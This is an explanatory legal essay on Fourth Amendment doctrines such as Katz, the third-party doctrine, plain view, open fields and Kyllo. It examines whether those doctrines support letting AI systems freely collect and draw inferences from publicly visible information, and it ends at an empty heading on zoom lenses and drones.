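# Plain View, Open Fields and AI: Whether Publicly Visible Information May Be Freely Collected and Inferred From

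## What counts as a search, and the argument from public visibility

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution limits the government's power to search people and take their belongings. It applies only to a "search" or a "seizure", and looking at something in open view is generally neither. An officer who walks down a street and sees a stolen bicycle through an open garage door has not conducted a search and needed no permission to look. One could extend this rule to argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may collect, keep and draw inferences from anything that a web page or a street shows to any passerby. Whether the rule supports that argument depends first on what American courts mean by a search.

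The Fourth Amendment protects people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Effects are movable belongings, such as a car. The Amendment also sets conditions for warrants, which are orders from a judge or magistrate permitting officers to search a particular place for particular things. Requiring these particulars prevents officers from searching indiscriminately. To get a warrant, officers must show probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location records, as a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in the place they want to search. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* explains that this standard is higher than reasonable suspicion but doesn't require officers to show that they are more likely right than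 wrong.

The Fourth Amendment requires a search to be reasonable, which ordinarily means that officers need a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies and a few other situations. If their conduct is neither a search nor a seizure, the Amendment requires no warrant, probable cause or suspicion, and it does not limit whom they do it to or how often.

The usual sanction for an unlawful search is suppression, which means that the trial court excludes the evidence. The Supreme Court adopted this remedy for federal trials in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). According to Justia's *Development of the Exclusionary Rule*, the Court apparently assumed that admitting illegally seized evidence would itself violate the Fourth Amendment. Courts still admit the evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved defective, and the trial judge in *Chatrie* did so after finding that the warrant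 plainly violated the Amendment. Suppression also helps only defendants, so it does nothing for someone whom the police watch for a year and never charge.

### Two tests for a search

For a long time the Court used a property test for searches, asking whether officers had physically intruded on something the Fourth Amendment protects. In Olmstead v. United States (1928), it held that wiretapping was not a search because the agents had not trespassed. In Goldman v. United States (1942), it reached the same conclusion about agents who placed a listening device against an office wall from the room next door.

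The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents believed that Katz was phoning in bets from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, so they attached a microphone and recorder to the outside of the public telephone booth he used each morning and recorded his half of the calls. The government pointed out that nothing had penetrated the booth, and that the booth was partly glass, so any passer-by could see Katz inside. The Court held that the agents had nevertheless carried out a search. It reasoned that Katz had entered the booth to shut out "the uninvited ear", and that he kept his right to do so even though people could see him.

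Courts still use a test that Justice John Marshall Harlan set out in a concurring opinion. A government act is a search if it intrudes on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable.

The older trespass test survived alongside the *Katz* test. In *United States v. Jones*, decided in 2012, police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. The Supreme Court found a search without asking what the driver expected, because a car is an "effect" and the officers had physically intruded on it to get information. As Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Jones* (2012) summarizes the ruling, the *Katz* test added to the trespass test and did not replace it. Meeting either test is enough for a search. Software that reads a web page involves no such physical intrusion, so disputes about AI and public information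 depend mostly on *Katz*.

The argument from public visibility relies in particular on one sentence of the Katz opinion, which says that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public," even inside a home or office. In the next, less famous sentence, the Supreme Court added that what a person tries to keep private may be protected even in a place that the public can enter. The two sentences belong together because a person can expose some facts without exposing others. Everyone on the pavement could see Katz's face and posture through the glass of the phone booth, but he had not exposed his words to them. The opinion does not settle whether the Amendment protects a fact that a stranger could work out from several exposed ones.

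The Court reversed Katz's conviction because no magistrate had approved the surveillance, even though the agents had behaved well. They had strong grounds for suspicion before they started, made six recordings averaging about three minutes each, and stopped listening when they accidentally caught another person's voice. The Court accepted all of this and thought a magistrate could properly have approved exactly what they did. But the agents had set these limits themselves, and the Amendment requires someone other than the police to decide beforehand how far the police may go.

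Judges have criticized the *Katz* test since it was created. Justice Hugo Black dissented in that case because the Fourth Amendment's text refers to tangible things, and an overheard conversation is not tangible. Nearly sixty years later, Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately in *Chatrie*, complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to expect, and that courts are badly placed to decide either. His complaint has force, and it helps explain why a rule based on public visibility is attractive, since courts can at least determine whether an officer could have seen something from the street.

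### Information given to someone else

A person can also lose an expectation of privacy by giving information to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents were investigating a man whose rented warehouse had caught fire and turned out to contain a 7,500-gallon distillery. They served his two banks with grand jury subpoenas, which do not require a judge to find probable cause. The banks handed over copies of his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Supreme Court held that Miller had no protected interest in these records. He had given the banks the information voluntarily, and their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. A depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass the information on, even if he assumed the bank would use it only for banking. The Court relied partly on the sentence in *Katz* about knowing exposure, but did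 not quote the sentence that follows it.

Three years later, the Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A man had robbed a woman in Baltimore and then begun making threatening phone calls to her. At the request of the police, who had no warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a line but not the conversations. It recorded a call from Smith's home to the victim. The Court held that this was not a search, since Smith had voluntarily given the number to the company to place the call. The two decisions make up the third-party doctrine, under which a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else.

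*Smith* also contains an early ruling on machines. Smith conceded that he could have expected no privacy if a human operator had connected his call, but argued that automatic switching equipment was different. It retained less than an operator would, he said, because the company did not usually record local calls. The Court answered that the company was free to record them, and saw no reason for automation to change the result. The ruling supports the view that a machine may do whatever a person may, but less strongly than it appears to, because the Court did not have to consider a machine that detects and retains far more than any operator could.

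Justice Potter Stewart observed in dissent that a list of the numbers someone has called can reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life", though each number is dull by itself. Justice Thurgood Marshall, also dissenting, objected to the idea that callers assume a risk when they have no realistic way of doing without a telephone. He also thought the reasoning was circular, because if expectations of privacy depend on known risks, the government could shrink the Fourth Amendment's protection simply by announcing that it will monitor the mail. He thought the question should be which risks people should have to run in a free society.

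The Court has since refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*. Congress had restricted federal access to bank records much earlier, in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to give customers notice and a chance to object before a bank discloses their records. *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the law as essentially a reaction to *Miller*. A statute can therefore restrict how federal agents obtain records even when obtaining them is not a search.

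### Governments and everyone else

The Fourth Amendment binds federal agencies and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, states and cities, so a town police department is under the same rule as the FBI. It does not bind private companies or individuals. The Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that the Amendment does not apply to a private party's search. *Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons* (Andersen, 1989) notes that this is so even when the search is clearly illegal. Private people who act at the government's behest are an exception, because they become its agents. Otherwise, as the Court remarked in *Katz*, a person's right to be let alone by other people is largely a matter for state law.

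The rule that the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and its agents has odd consequences. After *Carpenter*, police need a warrant to obtain a customer's location history from a phone company, but the Amendment leaves the company free to compile and exploit that history. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in that case, warned that some of the greatest threats to privacy may now come from private companies, and that the public should not assume the Court could protect them. In *The Fourth Amendment State Agency Requirement*, Gray (2024) goes further and disputes the rule, arguing that it has little basis in case law, that the Amendment's text does not require it, and that its survival owes much to efforts to defend racial segregation. Under current law, however, a company that assembles a dossier does not violate the Fourth Amendment, and other laws determine whether it may assemble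 one.

### The argument in six premises

The case for letting AI systems freely collect and reason from public information uses two more terms. A lawful vantage point is a place, physical or online, where the observer has a right to be when looking. A public interface is a web page, network or programming interface that anyone can access without a login or special permission.

1. Observing what lies exposed to a lawful vantage point is not a search.
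2. A machine may observe whatever a person standing there could.
3. Whoever may observe something once may record it, and may combine it with other observations without limit.
4. What follows by reasoning from lawfully gained facts is itself lawfully gained.
5. A public interface is a lawful vantage point.
6. What police may do without a warrant, anyone may do.

Therefore AI systems, whoever runs them, may collect whatever a public interface shows and infer whatever follows from it.

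Each premise of this argument has some support. The first stays close to *Katz* and to the plain view and open fields decisions, and the second can draw on *Smith*. Common sense supports the third and fourth, since nobody thinks an officer must forget what he saw on yesterday's patrol or avoid drawing conclusions from it. The argument depends mostly on these last two premises, because without them it would permit a great deal of observation but very little else.

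The sixth premise is also intuitive, but the argument uses "may" in two senses. The intuition is that police are dangerous observers, since they can arrest people and help to imprison them, so if the law lets them look without asking, it would seem strange to forbid a florist from looking. In a Fourth Amendment case, however, "police may do this without a warrant" means that one constitutional limit does not apply. In the conclusion, "AI systems may do this" means that no law forbids it. The history of bank records shows that other laws can restrict even the government where the constitutional limit does not apply, and that limit never applied to florists.

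Judith Kemp, an invented example, is fifty-four and teaches music at a school in Dayton, Ohio. She has Parkinson's disease, a disorder of the nervous system that gradually impairs movement. Her husband and sister know about it, but her employer does not.

Kemp posts publicly under her own name, and last spring she announced that she was leaving her string quartet to free up her Thursday evenings. On a gardening forum, as "latefrost", she asked for pruning shears that need little grip, and some months later complained that her sweet peas had lost their scent. A friend's public wedding album shows her crossing a lawn with her right arm bent and still. She once posted a photograph of a handwritten recipe, and the writing in a newer one is noticeably smaller. License plate readers, cameras that record the plate, time and place of passing cars in a searchable database, have logged her car on six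 weekday mornings near a building that houses a dentist, an accountant and a neurology practice.

Each of these facts could be insignificant, since people leave quartets and visit accountants for many reasons. In an argument the Court rejected in *Chatrie*, the government's lawyers similarly said that a single stop at a doctor's office does not identify the reason for the visit. In Kemp's case, the other traces indicate the reason. A fading sense of smell, shrinking handwriting and an arm that does not swing are recognized early signs of Parkinson's disease. An AI system that connected "latefrost" to Judith Kemp and combined the posts, photographs and journeys could report the illness as probable.

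Suppose the Dayton police run such a system, with access to the plate records, and a life insurer obtains the same material and does the same. Nobody has entered Kemp's house, opened her mail or questioned her doctor. If all six premises hold, the police have not conducted a search and the insurer has done only what it was free to do, although both now know something she has told only two people.

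## Plain view, open fields and the lawful vantage point

The argument's first premise is that observing what is visible from a lawful vantage point is not a search. Read literally, this is close to settled law. In *Arizona v. Hicks*, Justice Antonin Scalia (1987) wrote for the Supreme Court that an officer who merely looks at what is already exposed, without disturbing it, does not search. The premise depends on a group of cases about looking from places where the public may go. Courts have no fixed name for the rule in those cases, so this report calls it the "public-vantage rule." It is separate from the plain view doctrine, which covers what police may take, and the open fields doctrine, which covers where they may walk.

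### Taking, entering and looking

The plain view doctrine covers officers who are already lawfully in a private place and come across evidence of something else. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), Justice Potter Stewart explained that they may seize it without another warrant if they can tell immediately that it is evidence. He warned that police may not use the doctrine to search one object after another "until something incriminating at last emerges." He also thought the discovery had to be accidental, but only three other justices joined that part of his opinion.

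In *Horton v. California* (1990), the Court rejected the requirement that officers come across plain-view evidence by accident. A police sergeant had good grounds to search a robbery suspect's home for both the stolen property and the weapons, but the warrant mentioned only the property. He did not find the property, but he found the weapons, as he had hoped, and took them. The Court upheld the seizure because his hope of finding the weapons had not widened the search.

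*Horton* left three conditions for a plain-view seizure. Police must not have violated the Fourth Amendment in reaching the place from which they saw the item, the item's incriminating character must be immediately apparent, and they must have lawful access to the item itself. An officer on the pavement who sees marijuana plants through a living-room window has seen them lawfully, but ordinarily needs a warrant to go in and seize them.

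Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in *Horton* that the plain view doctrine addresses concerns about seizures. Looking at an item already in view invades nobody's privacy, and any invasion of privacy by the police happened before the item came into view. The doctrine therefore assumes that the looking was lawful and cannot be used to prove it. It also has little bearing on copying, because the Court held in *Hicks* that writing down a serial number is not a seizure, since it does not meaningfully interfere with anyone's possession of the number or the equipment.

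The open fields doctrine dates from *Hester v. United States* (1924). Federal officers hid on a South Carolina farm and watched Hester hand over a jug of moonshine. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected Hester's claim because the Fourth Amendment protects persons, houses, papers and effects, but not open fields. In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), two Kentucky narcotics agents walked around a locked gate with a "No Trespassing" sign, kept going when someone shouted at them to come back, and found a field of marijuana more than a mile from Oliver's house. The Court held that this was not a search, whether or not the agents had trespassed.

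The doctrine does not extend to the curtilage, the area immediately around a home, which the Fourth Amendment protects like the home. In *United States v. Dunn* (1987), officers crossed several fences on a Texas ranch and shone a flashlight into a barn sixty yards from the house, where they saw a drug laboratory. To decide whether the barn lay within the curtilage, the Court considered how close it was to the house, whether a fence around the house also enclosed it, what the owner used it for, and what he had done to keep passers-by from looking in. The Court concluded that the barn was outside the curtilage and that the officers had not conducted a search, because they were standing in an open field when they looked in.

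The open fields doctrine can therefore give police a lawful vantage point that other people don't have. A neighbor who walked around Oliver's gate would have been trespassing, while the agents who did so were not conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment. This counts against the sixth premise, that anyone may do what police may do without a warrant. The Court's reasons also concern land, and would be hard to extend to someone's letters, photographs or posts, which seem much closer to the "papers" that the Amendment mentions.

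### Looking from where the public goes

The argument about AI depends on cases like *California v. Ciraolo* (1986). Police in Santa Clara had an anonymous tip that a man was growing marijuana in his backyard. Two fences, six and ten feet high, blocked the view from the ground, so officers flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet. They recognized the plants and used what they had seen to get a warrant. The yard was within the curtilage, so the open fields doctrine did not apply. The Court still held, 5–4, that the officers had not searched it, because anyone flying in that public airspace could have looked down and seen the plants.

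Justice Lewis Powell, who had written the majority opinion in *Oliver*, dissented. He observed that airline passengers get a fleeting, anonymous glimpse of the yards below, without knowing whose yards they are or looking for anything in them. To compare the officers with passengers, the majority had to imagine passengers who behaved like officers. Powell's objection bears directly on automated collection, because a system that looks up a named person has very little in common with a passenger glancing out of a plane window.

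The Court considered a lower flight in *Florida v. Riley* (1989). A sheriff's deputy in a helicopter at 400 feet looked through gaps in the roof of a greenhouse behind Riley's mobile home and saw marijuana. Five justices found no search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Byron White, writing for four of them, relied largely on the fact that the helicopter was flying legally and that any member of the public could have flown there too.

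Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the fifth vote but thought this was the wrong test, because aviation rules exist to protect safety, not privacy. She asked whether people flew at 400 feet often enough that Riley could not reasonably expect to go unobserved. She voted against him because he had offered no evidence that such flights were rare. The four dissenters also thought the answer depended on how often the public flew that low, but they would have ruled for Riley. A majority of the justices therefore agreed that people can reasonably expect privacy even from a lawful vantage point, if the public rarely uses it.

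This affects how to read "lawful" in the first premise. A wedding album that strangers regularly browse would probably satisfy O'Connor. A place that anyone could reach but almost nobody does is a harder case, and the premise as stated treats the two alike.

Some critics reject the public-vantage rule altogether. Frommer and Windham, lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a public-interest firm that litigates for property rights, argue in their talk outline *Fourth Amendment and Agriculture* that the Court has defined "search" far too narrowly. They would count any purposeful investigative act directed at a person or their property. By that definition, the Santa Clara officers searched the yard when they looked for marijuana from a plane, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But a detective who walks along a street checking parked cars for a stolen one would be searching too. Courts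 would then have to decide which of these everyday searches are reasonable without a warrant, a question the present definition lets them avoid.

On both flights, the officers could see the plants with the naked eye. The Court dealt separately with observation through special devices in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) and *Kyllo v. United States* (2001).

### Moving the turntable

An officer who moves an object even slightly has gone beyond looking. In *Hicks*, someone had fired a bullet through the floor of an apartment and injured the man below. The emergency allowed police to enter without a warrant and look for the shooter, other victims and weapons. They found three guns and a stocking-cap mask. Officer Nelson also noticed two sets of expensive stereo equipment, which looked out of place in the squalid apartment. He could read some of the serial numbers without moving anything,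 but he had to turn a Bang & Olufsen turntable around or upside down to find its number. He phoned the numbers in, learned that the turntable had been stolen in an armed robbery, and seized it.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that Nelson had searched the turntable by moving it. Reading the visible numbers was permissible, because the emergency had brought him into the room and looking at what was in front of him did not further invade the occupant's privacy. Moving the equipment exposed something concealed and had nothing to do with finding a gunman. Scalia wrote that a search is a search "even if it happens to disclose nothing but ..." Nelson could have moved the turntable if he had had probable cause to think it was stolen, since he could then have seized it, but the state had conceded that he had only a reasonable suspicion.

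Powell dissented here as well. He thought that distinguishing between looking at a suspicious object and moving it a few inches trivialized the Fourth Amendment. If the computer had matched one of the visible numbers, the evidence would have been admissible, so the outcome depended on where the manufacturer had printed a number. He has a point about the arbitrariness, but an officer can apply the majority's rule on the spot, and it reflects a real difference between finding something exposed and exposing it oneself.

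An officer's right to look at an object does not include a right to move it. Suppose an officer comes to Judith Kemp's house about a burglary and sees a pill bottle on the kitchen counter. He may read the label and learn what she takes if it faces him, but he may not turn the bottle around if the label faces the wall, even though the label is the same and turning it takes only a second.

*Hicks* also gives the other side some support. Nelson's department checked the numbers against a national computer listing of stolen property, and no justice who wrote an opinion objected. Powell assumed that police could run a visible number through the computer and use the result. This is a simple case of combining an observation with other records, though looking up stolen goods is very different from building a profile of a music teacher.

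### Permission to knock

Some vantage points are lawful only because someone allows visitors to stand there. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police had an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana in his house. A detective took a drug-sniffing dog onto the front porch, where it sat down at the door to signal that it had found the source of the smell. Police used the dog's signal to get a warrant and found the plants. The Court held, by five votes to four, that bringing the dog to the porch was itself a search.

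A front porch is part of the curtilage, so the detective needed permission to be on it. Scalia, again writing for the majority, accepted that homeowners give everybody an implied license to come up the path, knock, wait briefly and leave if nobody answers. Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters use this license, and police may use it as well. But the license is limited to a particular purpose as well as a particular area, and no custom invites strangers to bring a trained dog to the door to look for evidence. Scalia suggested that most people who found a visitor exploring their front path with a metal detector would call the police.

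Justice Samuel Alito replied for the dissenters that the law of trespass had never contained such a rule. The detective had come up the ordinary path in daylight and stayed for a minute or two. Police may also knock on a door to gather evidence by talking to whoever opens it, so Alito found it odd to say that an investigative purpose put the detective outside the license.

*Jardines* is in some tension with *Horton*, where the Court held that it didn't matter what the sergeant hoped to find. Scalia answered that the officers' behavior revealed their purpose, so there was no need to examine their private thoughts. An officer who knocks while privately hoping to smell marijuana is doing what visitors do, but one who brings a dog to sniff the door is not. This distinction seems workable, but it depends on customs that everyone knows, which newer kinds of places may not have.

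*Jardines* applies where an observer's right to be somewhere comes from an invitation, and courts then have to ask what the invitation was for. It does not restrict looking from a public street, where an observer needs no permission.

The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Looking at something already visible from a place where the public commonly goes is not a search, so long as the observer disturbs nothing and keeps to the terms of any permission to be there. Anyone who applies the premise to AI has to show that the particular system meets these conditions, not only that it reached the information without breaking in.

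### The case against open fields

The narrower premise does not need the open fields doctrine, so the doctrine's many critics do not undermine it. Windham's *The Open Fields Doctrine Is Wrong* reports an estimate of the doctrine's reach that he and David Warren made for the Institute for Justice. Even assuming that the curtilage extends 100 feet from every structure in the country, they found that only about 4% of private land could qualify, which leaves the other 96%, nearly 1.2 billion acres, open to warrantless entry. They campaign against the doctrine, but their main assumption tends to understate its reach. The estimate measures how much land police may enter, not how often they enter it.

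Holmes wrote in *Hester* that the distinction between house and field was "as old as the common law," citing William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist whose *Commentaries* American lawyers relied on. Windham points out that the cited pages are about burglary, which naturally concerns houses. When Blackstone discussed trespass, he treated every unauthorized entry on another person's land as a wrong, even if the land was unfenced. The judge in *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), an English case about royal messengers who broke into a writer's home to search his papers, remarked that a man could sue an intruder merely for bruising his grass.

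The legal scholar Brian Sawers has defended the doctrine by arguing that the American colonies did not accept Blackstone's rule. In 1791, when the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, landowners had no power to exclude visitors from open land. Windham replies that they could still exclude people from land they had fenced, and that the officers in *Hester* and *Oliver* had entered fenced farms. A 1721 Pennsylvania statute supports him, since it forbade hunting or carrying a gun on another person's improved or enclosed land without permission. Windham has the stronger argument, but his evidence supports protecting enclosed or marked land and leaves Sawers's argument about truly open land largely intact.

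*Hester's Dubious Roots and Legacy* reaches a similar result differently, arguing that the founding-era curtilage included the fields, barns and storehouses around a home. If so, courts could protect many farms without adding anything to the Amendment's list.

Defenders of the open fields doctrine have a stronger argument in the Fourth Amendment's text, since land is not a person, house, paper or effect. James Madison's draft would have protected people's "other property," but Congress changed this to "effects," which the Court in *Oliver* read as leaving out land. Windham answers that the list gives examples of what officers may not search arbitrarily. The First Amendment mentions speech and the press, yet courts also use it to protect flag burning and silence. Windham's answer is more persuasive because the Court stopped reading the Fourth Amendment's list strictly in *Katz*, where it protected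 a telephone conversation. The Court should therefore explain why it still applies the strict reading to land alone.

*Oliver* also rested on the *Katz* test. Powell wrote that society has no interest in protecting the privacy of activities such as growing crops. He added that fences and signs do not generally stop people from viewing rural land, and that the public and police may lawfully survey it from the air. Windham thinks the doctrine fails even on this test. People camp, pray, quarrel and make love on their land, and every state has a trespass law that lets them keep others out. In a 2011 survey that he cites, 66.5% of respondents said that "No Trespassing" signs create a reasonable expectation of privacy. In a 1993 survey, respondents rated the search of a fenced and posted cornfield as more intrusive than a pat-down. Such surveys are better evidence of what people expect than of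 what the law should accept as reasonable, but they make it hard to argue that society sees no privacy interest in such land.

His best point is that the Court used a rule about looking from public places to justify entering private land. The agents in *Oliver* could not see the marijuana from any place open to the public, so they walked in until they could. The public's freedom to look at a field from a plane is a reason to let police do the same, but it does not explain why police may climb the fence. The same mistake is possible in arguments about AI.

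Practical concerns favor the defenders somewhat more. In *Oliver* the Court worried that officers would have to guess before every entry whether the fences were high enough and the signs numerous enough. Windham rightly notes that three years later *Dunn* left them to guess about the curtilage using four factors. But an officer in the middle of a thousand-acre ranch does not have to think about the curtilage, whereas a rule based on signs and fences would apply wherever he went.

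### States that reject the doctrine

State courts may read their own constitutions as more protective than the federal one, and Pennsylvania's highest court did so in July 2026 in *Punxsutawney Hunting Club, Inc. v. Pennsylvania Game Commission* (Brobson, 2026). Two clubs owned a combined 5,500 acres, which they had marked with signs, purple paint and locked gates. Game wardens had entered without a warrant at least 15 to 22 times since 2013, and one left a camera there for 78 days to try to catch someone feeding elk illegally. The court held that officials need a warrant, or a recognized exception, to enter land whose owner has taken enough steps to keep people out. It overruled its own 2007 decision and struck down two statutes that authorized the entries.

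As Reason's *Pennsylvania's top court unanimously rejects warrantless searches of private land* (2026) notes, all seven justices agreed that the open fields doctrine does not apply under the state constitution. Two would have extended protection to land with no signs or paint, a question the majority left open.

Brobson discusses seven states whose courts had already rejected the doctrine, most recently Montana in 1995. Pennsylvania makes eight.

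| State | Decision | Key words in the state constitution | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | *Falkner* (1924) | "possessions" | Woods about 300 yards from a home are protected |
| Tennessee | *Welch* (1926) | "possessions" | Protection covers land that someone actually possesses or occupies |
| Oregon | *Dixson* (1988) | "effects" | Owners must show, by barriers or signs, that they mean to exclude the public |
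| Vermont | *Kirchoff* (1991) | "possessions" | Posted land is protected; a 2018 decision applied this to game wardens |
| New York | *Scott* (1992) | "effects" | Fences, signs or other unmistakable indications are enough |
| Washington | *Johnson* (1994) | "private affairs" | Entering bounded and posted land intrudes on private affairs |
| Montana | *Bullock* (1995) | "effects," with a separate right of privacy | Officers need permission or a warrant where fences or signs bar entry |
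| Pennsylvania | *Punxsutawney* (2026) | "possessions" | Owners must take sufficient steps to exclude intruders |

The decisions based on "possessions" weaken the federal doctrine less than they appear to. The Pennsylvania court concluded from founding-era dictionaries, statutes and cases that the word included land. The clubs also cited a study by James Phillips, who found that Americans writing between 1760 and 1776 likely or clearly included land in 86% of their uses of "possessions." This is good evidence about Pennsylvania's constitution, but it also suggests that the drafters of the Fourth Amendment had a familiar word that covered land and used a different one. The rulings from Oregon, New York and Montana challenge *Oliver* more directly, because those states' constitutions, like the Fourth Amendment, protect "effects."

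Oregon's case also partly supports the worry about guesswork. The owners had put cables across the access routes and posted "No Hunting" signs, but they lost because officers could reasonably have thought that hiking was still allowed.

Other states have kept the doctrine. Courts in Kentucky, Michigan, New Hampshire and Texas did so even though their constitutions refer to "possessions," and Brobson also lists Nebraska, Indiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, New Jersey, California and North Dakota. Some of these courts gave practical reasons. A California appeals court reasoned in 1984 that hunting is heavily regulated, that requiring warrants would impede enforcement, and that a warden's visit to open range barely interferes with the owner's use of it. Pennsylvania's Game Commission also argued that the state has a constitutional duty to conserve wildlife. The court answered that wardens can still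 search unmarked land and get warrants when they learn of a violation, though it conceded that this may make their work harder.

The dispute continued through the autumn of 2026. By the end of October, Pennsylvania's governor had signed a law limiting searches by game wardens, according to Outdoor News' *Gov. Shapiro signs law limiting searches by Pennsylvania game wardens* (2026). In November, an Alabama appeals court ruled against landowners who had challenged warrantless entries. The landowners will take the case to the state's supreme court, according to the Institute for Justice's *Shoals Area Landowners Will Ask Alabama Supreme Court to Hear Case*.

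States that reject open fields can still accept the public-vantage rule. In *State v. Myrick* (1984), a marijuana grower in Washington had installed a fence, signs, electronic sensors and a platform for spotting intruders. Police identified his plants with the naked eye from 1,500 feet in the air, and the state's highest court held that this was not a search. In *Commonwealth v. Oglialoro* (1990), Pennsylvania's highest court objected to a police helicopter hovering fifty feet above a barn, but only because flying so low endangered people and property on the ground. The barn had a see-through roof, and the court accepted that the owner had exposed his plants to anyone flying lawfully overhead.

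A public road ran through the Punxsutawney club's land, and the club had planted evergreens along it to block the view. Under the 2026 ruling, a warden on that road does not need a warrant to spot an illegal bait pile through a gap in the trees, but he generally needs one to step off the road for a closer look.

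## Cameras, sensors and automated looking

The argument's second premise is that a machine may observe whatever a person standing in the same place could. Courts accepted simple aids to sight early on. In *United States v. Lee* (1927), the Coast Guard shone a searchlight on a motorboat carrying illegal liquor. The Supreme Court compared this to using field glasses and found it constitutional. In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), four justices took the same view of an officer shining a flashlight into a car at night. A majority later accepted the use of a flashlight in *Dunn*, the barn case.

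A flashlight shows an officer only what he would have seen in daylight. The Court went further in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), where police had followed a car using a radio beeper. According to Ferguson's *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025), the Court said police were free to use technology for "augmenting the sensory faculties bestowed upon them at birth." But it also noted that officers could have learned the same facts by watching from public places, so it still compared the technology with what a human observer could see.

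### The mapping camera

In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), a camera recorded more than any human observer could have seen. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to check emissions from power plants inside Dow's 2,000-acre chemical works in Midland, Michigan. When Dow refused a second inspection, the agency hired a firm, without seeking a warrant, to fly over the site with a mapping camera that cost more than $22,000. The firm took about 75 photographs, some from 1,200 feet, and enlargements showed power lines half an inch thick.

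The Court held, 5–4, that this was not a search. It thought the grounds of a chemical plant were more like an open field than the curtilage of a home. The camera was also conventional, and anyone with a plane and an aerial camera could have taken the same pictures. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that enhancing human vision "somewhat" raised no constitutional problem. He noted that the power lines were visible only because they stood out against snow, and that the photographs showed no identifiable faces. But he warned that police might need a warrant for "highly sophisticated surveillance equipment not generally available to the public," such as satellites.

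The decision goes beyond the second premise in what it allows police to do, since the camera recorded details that nobody in the plane could have made out. It also adds to the case against the sixth premise, because a private company might not have been free to do the same. Dow argued that trade secret law would have stopped its competitors from taking these photographs. Burger accepted that it might, but thought this irrelevant to what the government could do.

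Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting on the search question, objected that the majority had made privacy depend on the method of surveillance. He predicted that Fourth Amendment rights would undergo a "gradual decay as technology advances."

### The thermal imager

Burger's warning about unusual equipment became part of a rule in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). William Elliott, a federal agent, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers usually need powerful lamps, which give off heat. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague aimed a thermal imager at the house from a car across the street. The device turns invisible infrared radiation into a picture in which hot surfaces look white. It showed that the garage roof and one side wall were warmer than the rest of the house. Elliott used the scan, some tips and Kyllo's utility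 bills to get a warrant, and agents found more than 100 plants.

The Court held, 5–4, that the scan was a search and presumptively unreasonable without a warrant. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's rule, police search a home when they use "sense-enhancing technology" to learn anything about its interior that they could otherwise have learned only by physically intruding on a protected area. The rule applies at least where the technology "is not in general public use."

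The government replied that the crude image had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that in a home "all details are intimate details," including the serial number under the turntable in *Hicks*. He also wanted a rule that would cover the more powerful devices then in development.

Elliott was sitting in a public street, and the heat he measured had already left the house. His right to be there did not entitle him to use any instrument he liked. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that a passerby might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. That is true on some winter days, but the agents had not relied on anything a passerby could see at 3:20 in the morning.

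### When everyone has the device

More than a billion people now use AI models, so one could argue that AI is in general public use and that police may apply it to anything, including homes. The argument has some basis in the cases. Scalia accepted that technology can reduce privacy, since aircraft had exposed yards that were once hidden. And an officer who asks a chatbot to describe a photograph of a house taken from the pavement is using a tool the householder may well use too.

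Scalia said only that using an uncommon device on a home is a search. The words "at least" leave open whether using a common one in the same way would also be a search.

It is also unclear whether the technology itself must be in general use or the particular use of it must be common. People mostly use AI models to write, program and look things up, and very few use them to find out what is happening behind a neighbor's wall. If the condition reflects what people can reasonably expect of one another, it should depend on how common the second kind of use is. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned similarly in *Riley*, when she asked how often people actually flew at 400 feet. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, yet hardly anyone expects passers-by to scan their bedroom. A police system may also combine a familiar model with resources the public lacks, such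 as a network of street cameras or a government collection of faces.

Stevens thought the condition was a mistake. The majority had not said how much use counts as general, and he called the condition "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy probably grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He was right. Read literally, the condition would let a manufacturer narrow the Fourth Amendment's protection by cutting its prices. A defender could answer that people get used to new tools, and that courts have to measure expectations by something. But people can adapt to a tool without agreeing that the police may use it, as when someone buys thicker curtains because her neighbors have better cameras.

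*Kyllo* is also about homes, so it doesn't protect a pedestrian on a shopping street, whether or not the camera filming her is in general use. For most AI uses of public information, courts must therefore return to *Katz* and ask what privacy people can reasonably expect in public.

### Zoom lenses and drones

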